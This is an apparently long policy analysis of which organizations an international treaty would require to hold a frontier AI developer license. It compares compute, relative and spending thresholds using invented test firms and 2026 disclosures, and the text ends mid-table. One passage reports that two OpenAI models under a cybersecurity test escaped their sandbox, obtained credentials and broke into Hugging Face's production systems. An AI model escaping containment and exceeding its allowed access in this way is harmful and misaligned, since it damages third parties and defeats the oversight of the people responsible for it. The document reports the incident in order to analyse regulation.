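# Which organizations should need an international license to develop frontier AI

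## What an international developer license would be

A license is legal permission to do something that is otherwise prohibited. The authority that grants it can attach conditions, inspect the holder, and suspend or withdraw the permission. Banks and operators of nuclear power plants, for example, need licenses. To create an international developer license, states would agree by treaty that no organization may develop the most capable AI systems without one. No such license exists as of December 2026, though researchers and campaign groups have proposed similar schemes. Any treaty that adopted the license would have to state which organizations need it.

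That statement is the coverage rule. It consists of a trigger and usually a threshold. The trigger is the fact about an organization that makes it need a license, such as the size of its largest training run or its yearly revenue. The threshold is the number at which the trigger takes effect.

Many proposals set the threshold in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An AI model starts as a large set of random numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly as computers process huge amounts of data. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) and written in powers of ten; 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives figures of 2×10^21 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2×10^25 for GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold increase.

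Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so which systems count changes as the field advances. Belfield defines frontier models as those trained with the most compute to date that may also threaten national security. Others define them by their capabilities. The two definitions cover mostly the same models as long as more compute reliably brings more capability. Much of the difficulty in writing a coverage rule comes from models that meet one definition but not the other.

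### Organizations, models and uses

A law can regulate AI models, the uses of AI, or the organizations behind both. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares these three approaches using American examples. Its example of regulating models is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it. Its example of regulating uses is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans or insurance. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment for the state, because an algorithm decides who sees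 the advertisement.

American drug law regulates individual products, which suits drugs because what a manufacturer does after shipping a drug rarely makes it more dangerous. Much of financial law instead regulates the bank itself, because a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI developer resembles a bank.

Recent American policy has mostly regulated particular models, much as drug law regulates particular drugs. In June 2026 the federal government in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models, and the same administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a policy paper from the American advocacy group ARI, describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme. A Senate draft from September 2026 would give the federal government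 a standing power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the government blocks a company's model, the company can still train another. Under a developer licensing system, a company would need a license before it could start training frontier models.

Licensing can also be split by stage. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) shows how a regime could separately license the assembly of hardware, the training of a frontier model and its deployment. Microsoft would need a license for the data centers, and OpenAI would need one to train a model in them and another to release it. The developer license is instead a single license, required before any development begins, with conditions that last through training and release. Smith argues for starting early because a rival state could steal a powerful model trained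 in a badly secured computing cluster before any rule about deployment applies.

### How a treaty would put the license into effect

Treaties bind states, so an international license would in practice be a national license that each state has promised to require. Nuclear safety already works this way, with states issuing the licenses rather than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article 7 of the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires every party to license nuclear installations, prohibit anyone from operating one without a license, carry out inspections, and enforce license terms, including by revoking licenses. Article 8 requires each party to have a regulator with enough authority, competence, money and staff, separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Article 9 puts the prime responsibility for safety on the license holder.

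Oversight between states is light. Each party reports on what it has done, and the parties discuss one another's reports at meetings no more than three years apart. The debates are confidential, and parties that disagree about the text consult each other. The preamble calls the agreement an "incentive Convention". This kind of oversight would probably be too slow for frontier AI and rely too much on trust, since the leading models change within months and states have strong reasons to suspect each other of cheating.

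The convention's coverage was also easier to define than an AI treaty's would be, because it applies to land-based civil nuclear power plants, which are easy to identify. Even so, it sets conditions for ending coverage. The operator must have permanently removed all fuel from the core and stored it safely, and the regulator must have agreed to a decommissioning program. For plants that already existed, the convention required a prompt safety review, then upgrades, and plans for closure where upgrades were impossible. An AI treaty would need similar rules for organizations, which can split, merge, move abroad or run out of money while a model they trained remains on a server.

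### Who has proposed licensing developers

The closest proposal in the literature to a developer license is *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI. It would turn the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded into national regulators with power to license frontier developers. Coverage would depend on compute thresholds and "general intelligence benchmarks", but the brief gives a number only for compute. Developers would need a training license for any model above 10^25 operations. Applicants would have to present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down.

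Two other licenses would accompany that one. Cloud providers and data centers would need a license if their computing speed exceeded 10^17 operations per second. A facility running at that speed would take about three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the requirement would cover sites far smaller than the leading clusters. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would need the third license, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability. An organization would hold the development license, but the model it intends to train would determine whether it needs one. The brief also describes parallel national regulators, but no treaty requiring states to have them.

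The domestic regulation part of Belfield's scheme does not use the word "license". Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need a regulator's approval for particular runs. A compute threshold, around 10^26 when Belfield wrote and meant to rise, decides which runs qualify. One suggestion comes close to licensing the organization itself. Governments would authorize potentially risky frontier training only by developers who submit to oversight, and could deny everyone else the concentration of chips it needs. An International AI Agency would harmonize and monitor the national regimes, and a chip agreement would cut off the chip supply to countries whose regimes the agency had not certified. This gives states a material reason to join, which reports and review meetings do not. The design assumes, as Belfield openly says,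 that progress will keep coming largely from more compute. If algorithms improve enough to break that link, the case for these institutions weakens.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organization that would certify jurisdictions. According to Belfield, this organization would check whether a country regulates AI to the agreed standard, much as international bodies do in aviation and shipping, while an agency on the nuclear model would monitor firms and facilities directly. Belfield sees this as a difference of degree. A developer license could exist under either arrangement, because somebody in each country would still have to decide who needs it.

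A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that thinks superintelligence is likely to cause human extinction, would not license frontier developers at all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban all training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits would apply regardless of who does the training, so no record of good conduct would entitle a company to exceed the upper one. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4×10^24 operations to train, four times the upper limit.

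*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that treaty proposals set compute thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25. Trager and colleagues proposed 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI proposed 10^25. Most of the thresholds were lower than those in domestic law, which were 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a 2023 American executive order. The paper also discusses thresholds based on architecture, number of parameters, training data and expected capabilities, which, like compute, are properties of models. Few writers on treaties seem to have asked what fact about a *company* should bring it under the rules.

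The newest proposal that includes a permit is a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, interprets it as a permit system for labs that work on "advanced" AI, with a threshold that the department's secretary could adjust. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, instead emphasizes a pause on advanced development until the new regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise reports that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Both descriptions are closer to model approval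 than to a developer license. The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won a majority, but Wilkins notes that the party's moderates have not yet committed themselves.

Talks between states are still about testing. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Two months earlier, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the three agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role.

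### The case for regulating organizations

Nearly everyone else starts from the model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for starting from the organization. Their argument has several premises, which play different roles.

"Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance" first argues that models change too fast for any fixed technical description of the dangerous ones to stay accurate. Soon after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its strength to reinforcement learning and to the time it spent reasoning about each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly used less training compute (which is itself difficult to count) than the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies change more slowly than models. The 2025 paper counted five to ten American firms at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions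 or billions of dollars, and predicted that a list of such firms would stay accurate longer than a list of model properties. That forecast is more reliable for the largest firms than for a startup with one good idea.

Other risks do not come from any single model. A foreign state might steal a powerful algorithm that the developer failed to guard. An employee might sabotage the systems on which a firm's safety work depends, or the firm might quietly abolish an internal check on such employees. Rules about the properties of models would not cover any of these risks. Some dangers also arise only when a company runs certain models together, such as a highly capable autonomous agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weak model that has that knowledge. The premise that some risks do not come from any single model seems the strongest, because it would hold even if models stopped changing.

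It is also hard to define a "new model", because developers fine-tune existing models, combine them, and add software that lets them use tools. If every adjustment legally counted as a new model, developers would have to file paperwork constantly. If only large adjustments counted, someone would have to define "large" for techniques that don't exist yet. A rule for organizations can avoid this problem by requiring regular reports on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything the developer is training, storing or running. The developer would also report major decisions between those reports, whatever it calls them.

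Of these premises, only the one about speed bears directly on which developers a regime should supervise. The trouble with the term "new model" and the risks outside any model are reasons to supervise everything a developer does, but they help little in choosing the developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognize this. They would prefer to cover firms by yearly spending, and give $1 billion on AI research and development as an illustration, but they also allow for a statute that covers any developer with at least one model above 10^26 operations and then regulates the whole organization. So one can accept the case for a developer license and still use compute to decide who needs one.

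Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that dangerous capability may spread until models well behind the frontier can help people make biological weapons, and that rules aimed at a few large firms would then no longer be enough. They maintain that such rules would still be necessary, because the firms with the most powerful systems would go on creating risks that nobody else creates. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to the risks these rules would miss. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, and doubt that strict controls on possessing models would work without intensive cooperation between states. A developer license has the same limit, because it can govern the organizations that push capability forward but can't recall models that many people already have.

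### Tests for a trigger, and six test firms

A license trigger should first track risk, covering developers whose work could do severe harm and exempting the rest. Like most legal triggers, it will always be a proxy, so it should be judged by how often it errs and in which direction. It could miss a dangerous developer if it is too narrow, or, if it is too broad, burden harmless companies and give a small staff of expert regulators too much to do.

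Because the license is a permission to begin, the trigger must also be knowable before training starts. This counts against using the model's capability, the most natural candidate. Developers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it, as Belfield points out, and sometimes only after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a capability trigger would also discourage firms from looking for dangerous properties, because finding one would bring them under regulation.

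Other states have to be able to check the test for who needs a license. Each party to the treaty would be relying on its rivals' regulators, and a fact that only the home government can see invites suspicion. Compute is fairly easy to check, since the chips come from a concentrated supply chain and large training runs need large physical sites. The test should also be hard to evade. A developer could divide its spending among several companies so that none of them reaches the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long experience of treating such companies as one, for example under banking law's tests of common control, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms. Those tests are part of domestic law, however, and a treaty would need its own version for sister companies in different countries.

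Finally, the trigger for requiring a license should keep covering the right organizations as they grow or shrink. An organization that needed a license at its peak may shrink to a few employees and a server, and an unknown one may reach the frontier within a year.

The table describes six invented firms on which to try these tests. Money is in US dollars per year, and "position" compares the capability of the firm's best model with that of the best model in the world, regardless of how much compute was used.

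| Firm | Revenue | AI research spending | Largest training run (operations) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 billion | $25 billion | 4×10^26 | At the frontier |
| B | $4 billion | $3 billion | 7×10^25 | At the frontier |
| C | None | $2 billion | 2×10^26 | At the frontier, but unreleased |
| D, a retailer | $80 billion | $0.3 billion | 2×10^25 | Two years behind |
| E | $0.1 billion | $0.05 billion | 3×10^24, added to another firm's open model trained with 8×10^25 | Near the frontier |
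| F | $0.1 billion, down from $0.9 billion | $0.1 billion, down from $1.5 billion | 3×10^26, two years ago | Still holds that model |

A is the easy case. B has reached the same level with less than a fifth of A's compute, and C has done so without selling anything or showing its model to the public. If the purpose of the license is to govern whoever advances the frontier, A, B and C should need one, and D should not, despite its revenue. E and F are harder cases. E started from an open model, which anybody may download and modify, and performed less than 4 percent of the operations behind the result. Its budget would barely cover a compliance department, but its model is close to the best. F does little new work, but a thief who broke into its servers could steal the product of a 3×10^26-operation run.

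## The largest training run

Under the most common trigger, a developer would need a license once it trains, or sets out to train, a model using more than a set number of operations. California's 2025 law SB 53 already defines a class of developers this way. It requires them to publish and report information rather than get a license, but a treaty could borrow the definition.

The statute, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and has used or intends to use enough computing power to pass that threshold. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A system that only forecasts the weather would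 therefore fall outside the law, however large its training run.

The reference to intention is useful for a license. A California developer becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26. A license has to apply before the run starts, so a treaty would need to cover anyone who "intends to train" such a model. SB 53 also puts no time limit on "has trained", so a firm that passed the threshold once remains a frontier developer indefinitely. Firm F would still be one because of its run two years ago.

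SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Whether a firm that modifies another developer's model must also count the compute used to train it is a separate question. SB 53 adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates when it decides which frontier developers are large, but its compute test refers only to the "person" who trains the model. A corporate group could try to stay below the compute threshold by giving the original run to one subsidiary and the reinforcement learning to another, so a treaty should add up the group's compute as well as its revenue.

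### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the size of a run before starting it with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, so the rule counts only "active" parameters.

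Suppose a developer plans a model with 200 billion active parameters (2×10^11) and 80 trillion tokens of training data (8×10^13). The rule gives 6 × 2×10^11 × 8×10^13 = 9.6×10^25 operations, 4 percent below California's threshold. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. If this adds 10 percent to the compute, the total is 1.056×10^26, which exceeds the threshold. Any further training that added more than about 4 percent would also exceed it, including fine-tuning months after release.

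### The case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve regulators' attention. Heim also co-wrote a similar defense, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI. The argument rests on four premises: more compute brings more capability and so more risk, developers can know how much compute a run will use before training, outsiders can verify that amount, and only a few firms can afford large runs.

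Both works defend compute as an initial filter. They argue that crossing the threshold should lead to notification, testing and risk assessment, whose results should decide what the developer has to do. Errors then do fairly little harm, since a harmless firm above the threshold only faces some extra paperwork. Under a licensing rule, the threshold alone would decide which firms need permission to proceed. So even someone who accepts this defense could reasonably want more than a compute threshold before requiring a license.

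The premise that developers know the figure in advance is the strongest, because they choose the number of parameters and tokens before they rent or build the computers. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it.

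Reinforcement learning makes the forecast less exact because a developer may keep training for as long as the model improves. The developer in the example above could honestly plan to stop at 9.9×10^25 and then find a good reason to continue. A treaty could require a license for any planned run above, say, 80 percent of the threshold, or require the developer to pause and apply before crossing it. Pausing is practical because developers save copies of a model throughout training and can resume from them.

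Outsiders can estimate the computation used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed achieved in training, and the length of the run. For example, 25,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed, perform a total of 10^19 operations per second. They would need 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, to reach 10^26 operations.

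The estimate is much rougher than the formula suggests. Inspectors would also need to know how much of the chips' time went to training rather than serving customers, and the numerical precision of the work. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, puts the gain at 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin chips when a developer moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. SB 53 counts operations the same way at either precision. The same chips running for the same months could therefore have done 10^26 operations or more than 4×10^26, and only someone with access to the training software could tell which.

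Public estimates of training compute have been wrong by a wide margin. Nesov had guessed that the original run for Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 operations at 8-bit precision. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year had used less than 10^26, and Nesov halved the estimate of the number of chips involved. Nesov is a careful observer, and Anthropic is one of the most closely watched companies in the world. Inspectors can verify training compute if they have legal access to logs and data centers, which a treaty can grant, but without that access a rival state would have to guess.

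On chips that each perform 4×10^14 useful operations per second and rent for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million. A run of 10^25 would cost about $14 million. These figures leave out salaries, data and experiments, and they fall as chips improve. Firm E, one of the test firms, spends $50 million a year on research, so it could afford a run at 10^25 but not at 10^26. The premise that few firms can afford a large run is therefore plausible at the higher threshold but already doubtful at the lower one.

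*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many foundation models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028. Its 90 percent interval is 103 to 306 models for 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 for 10^26, and it expects the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year. There would be fewer licenses than models, because a firm with a dozen large models needs only one license. The forecast may also be too high if it relies on public estimates of compute that were too high. Even so, a fixed threshold that covers a handful of companies when diplomats agree on it seems likely to cover many more a few years later.

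### What belongs in the count

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who prefer to regulate by spending, object that "training compute" isn't well defined. They ask whether it includes compute used for synthetic data, failed runs and continual learning. SB 53 doesn't clearly settle any of these questions, and the answer to each could determine whether a developer crosses the threshold.

Synthetic data is training material generated by another AI model. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, since the model isn't being trained. If a model with 10^12 active parameters generates 10^13 tokens, that takes 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of California's threshold. This compute clearly contributes to the new model, whose training data would be worse without it. But if the developer uses the same data to train five models, the law could count the full amount toward each model or divide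 it among them. And if the developer bought the data, it may not know how much compute was used to generate it.

Failed runs are easier to count. If a developer uses 4×10^25 operations on a run that goes wrong, then starts again from random weights, the abandoned work adds nothing to the final model's capabilities, except perhaps a lesson about what to avoid. A rule meant to track capability should therefore leave it out. If the developer instead restarts from a copy saved halfway through, the first half counts. The failure may not affect whether the organization is covered, though. SB 53 refers to initiating training and to what the developer intends to use, which suggests that a firm is covered from the start of a run that it means to take past 10^26 operations, whatever happens afterwards.

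Continual learning means that a developer keeps training a model while people use it. A model that began with 9×10^25 operations and receives 2×10^24 more each month would pass 10^26 in the sixth month, without a launch, announcement or new name. SB 53's clause on later modifications covers this if the monthly updates are "material", which a developer could dispute. A licensing rule can address this the same way it does reinforcement learning, by requiring permission before the update that would take the running total over the threshold.

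A developer might also exploit these ambiguities deliberately. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to keep or improve a model's capabilities with less training compute. A developer can fine-tune an existing model or reuse an older one, for example by training a new model to imitate its answers. It can also train a small model and then expand it into a larger one, or use more compute when a smaller model answers questions, so that it reasons for longer.

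Better drafting can close much of this gap. SB 53 already counts fine-tuning. A treaty could also count the compute behind every earlier model whose parameters or outputs went into the new one, at least where the same group of companies trained both. That would deal with most reuse and expansion, but it would require a more complicated calculation and long records. A broader count also covers more harmless firms. If a small company trains a chatbot on a frontier model's answers, the frontier model's compute could be far larger than the company's own.

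However it is drafted, a training threshold doesn't count the compute a developer uses after training, so it leaves out whatever a model such as o1 gains from reasoning for longer. Raising or lowering the threshold won't fix this, because two models with identical training may perform very differently depending on how long they run. A treaty would have to address these gains by judging models by what they can do, or by overseeing the data centers where they run.

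These difficulties are real, but most of them matter only near the threshold. Firm A, at 4×10^26, is covered by any method of counting, and Firm D would have to be undercounting fivefold to belong above 10^26. Tax law is enforced despite worse ambiguities. A more serious problem is that the right compute threshold changes over time.

### Why a fixed number drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. They improve the architecture of the network, the mixture of training data, and the methods of training. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that these gains in algorithmic efficiency amount to about a factor of six per year. If that continues, the compute needed to match a model trained today with 10^26 operations falls as follows:

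| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8×10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 |

A treaty takes time to negotiate and ratify. If states agreed on a threshold of 10^26 operations and the treaty entered into force two years later, an unlicensed developer could by then train a model that would have taken 3.6×10^27 operations with the methods known when talks began. A lower threshold would postpone the problem, but in about two and a half years a run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would match what takes 10^26 now.

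The sixfold figure is an average, and the future rate could be quite different. Gains also reach different developers at different times. Firm B matches A with 5.7 times less compute, so at this rate its methods need to be only about a year ahead of A's. Firm D has used more than a quarter of B's compute and is still two years behind. One can't infer much from the number of operations a firm has performed without also knowing how good its methods are, and firms guard those closely.

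At a given time and with given methods, more compute reliably produces a better model, but compute tracks capability only loosely across several years or between firms with different methods. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that regulators will have to update the thresholds. California's yearly review is one way to do this, although the department can only recommend that the legislature make a change. Changing the threshold would be slower still under a treaty that required every party's consent.

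Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the license's purpose. If the license is meant to control models above a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, and more firms will need a license. If it is meant to govern whoever is advancing the frontier, the threshold should rise as the leaders train larger models. A single threshold can't do both, so drafters who disagree about the purpose will disagree about the threshold even if they agree on the facts about compute.

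### Thresholds that follow the leader

A relative threshold suits the aim of governing the frontier. It covers any developer whose largest run is within a set factor of the largest run by anyone. If the factor is ten and the record is 4×10^26, the threshold is 4×10^25. The threshold rises with each new record. Kumar and Manning found that this keeps the workload steady. Their median forecast was that 14 to 16 models would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run each year from 2025 to 2028.

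The table applies two fixed thresholds and the relative one to the test firms.

| Firm | Largest run | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? | Within a factor of ten of the largest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4×10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 7×10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 2×10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | 2×10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| E | 3×10^24 of its own | No | Only if the base model's compute counts | Only if the base model's compute counts |
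| F | 3×10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The relative threshold does best here because, unlike either fixed threshold, it covers A, B and C and leaves out the retailer. But a single larger training run can change this result. If A now trains a model with 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 10^26 and B no longer needs a license, even though its staff, methods and model are the same. If A's larger run disappoints, B is still at the frontier.

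A government could exploit the same mechanism to free its own companies from the license by paying for one enormous, wasteful run. A treaty could guard against this by tying the threshold to the third-largest developer's biggest run, or by requiring the treaty's governing body to approve every increase.

A relative threshold is also harder to apply because the leading companies usually keep the sizes of their training runs secret. A developer can compare its plans with a fixed number by itself, but for a relative threshold it has to know the size of the largest run. An international authority could collect the figures in confidence and announce the threshold twice a year. Anyone could then multiply the threshold by ten to learn the size of the largest run, so the authority would have to round the threshold or the leading company would have to accept the disclosure.

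The distance could in principle be measured instead in effective compute, which multiplies the number of operations by the efficiency of the developer's methods. B's 7×10^25 operations would then count as about 4×10^26 by A's standards, and a large run by A would not push B out unless it also produced a much better model. But calculating B's multiplier requires testing B's model against A's. That test measures capability, and the regulator would get the result only after the training run that the license was supposed to authorize.

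### Anthropic's disclosure and the dispute over 10^25

Until recently, firm B would have looked contrived. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published a curve of its models' pretraining loss in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. At the same time, the company revealed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some considerably fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier.

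Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation of AI research, but wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

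The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from McCandlish that backslashN relays. It therefore counts the same main stages of training as SB 53, and most of the year's Claude models would not be frontier models under California's definition. backslashN calls this very bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if smaller clusters are enough. Another commenter in the same discussion concludes that secret projects are easier than assumed in Plan A and that a pause could not last as long.

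Nesov thinks the damage is smaller. Anthropic was describing only most of its models, so the strongest, the Mythos and Fable series, may have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov also thinks the relevant figure is the compute needed for the most dangerous capabilities. If Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 operations, as Nesov guesses, and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. That is a fair point about today, but at the rate Ho and colleagues found, it would hold for only a few months.

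The disclosure also weakens a developer license less than it weakens rules about individual models. When the trigger is an organization's largest run, one model above the threshold is enough to require a license for the whole firm. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic would need a license at a threshold of 10^26, even though most of its models fall below it. A frontier developer would be exempt only if it had reached the frontier without any run above the threshold. Anthropic's figures show that this is technically possible, and an entrant with good methods and a modest budget would have good reason to try, since staying under 10^26 would save money and paperwork.

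Anthropic's remedy is to lower the threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has proposed 10^25 for large developers' models since June 2026. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that models above 10^25 pose systemic risk. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes, without access to its competitors' figures, that it trains more efficiently than they do and so has more models between the two thresholds.

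McCandlish also cited an incident that the higher threshold had missed, almost certainly the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, describes how OpenAI gave two models a cybersecurity test with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software separating it from the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, obtained credentials and broke into parts of its production systems. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

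The compute threshold is less clearly to blame. California's government said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But the law also limits reports by the harm done. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury, or a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage, and the break-in doesn't appear to have caused any of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, and a lawyer might argue that the escape qualifies. Even so, OpenAI could probably have made the same case for not reporting if the compute threshold had been 10^25. The incident is therefore only weak evidence about the compute threshold, though it is good evidence that the law should define incidents more broadly.

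California's government has since gone beyond choosing a threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. If the baseline applies to every AI company, the compute threshold will matter only for any additional duties. A license couldn't easily cover every AI company, because the licensing authority would spend most of its time on firms like D.

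David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations is far too low. He was responding on November 30 to a call for federal legislation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sacks argued that the threshold would cover smaller firms and independent developers whose systems are much less capable than the leading ones, EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Compliance has fixed costs that a rich laboratory can absorb but a startup may not, so the rule would protect established companies from competition. According to the article, leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

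Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison. Some frontier models used less than ten times the 10^25 threshold, so a threshold a hundred times below the largest runs may be only a few times below the most efficient ones. The argument about fixed costs still holds, because a run at 10^25 costs perhaps $14 million on the assumptions above, which a well-funded startup could afford. Anthropic answers that its proposal concerns large developers. A second test, such as the $500 million in revenue that SB 53 uses to define them, could exempt small firms whatever they train. That answer depends on how well the second test is designed, and a treaty that used compute alone would not exempt small firms.

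McCandlish's point that the change would fall most heavily on Anthropic is also weaker for a license than for rules about models. If every model above the threshold needs its own tests and reports, a company with many models between 10^25 and 10^26 has a lot of extra work. A developer license adds little work for a company that already holds one for its larger runs. The new burden falls on firms that have never needed a license. In the test group, these are B, which ought to have one, and D, which can easily afford it but does nothing that the license is meant to control. Any startup in D's range would face the same requirement without D's $80 billion in revenue.

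Anthropic has also written a federal bill, which leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticizes the bill for letting outside evaluators certify themselves and for requiring the Commerce Department to go to court to block a model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and would never let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could strengthen the rules. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws.

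That rigidity would be especially harmful for a compute threshold. Overriding SB 53 would presumably end California's yearly review of its definitions, and a threshold that only Congress can change could easily stay the same for several years. If the sixfold estimate is right, a threshold of 10^25 operations would by the third year exempt models that would take 2×10^27 operations to train with today's methods, five times as many as firm A's largest run.

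## Annual spending on compute and research

In 2026 Anthropic advanced the frontier partly with models that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but it spent billions of dollars on research that year. A spending trigger would identify frontier developers by their yearly spending on AI. An organization would need a license once that spending passed a set amount, however small its individual training runs.

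Three amounts are easy to confuse. The cost of a training run is what a developer pays for the computation that produces one model. Yearly compute spending covers all the chips a developer pays for that year, including those used to serve customers. Yearly research spending leaves those out but adds salaries, data and the other costs of developing models.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, has broken down the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table lists these expenses in millions of dollars.

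| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
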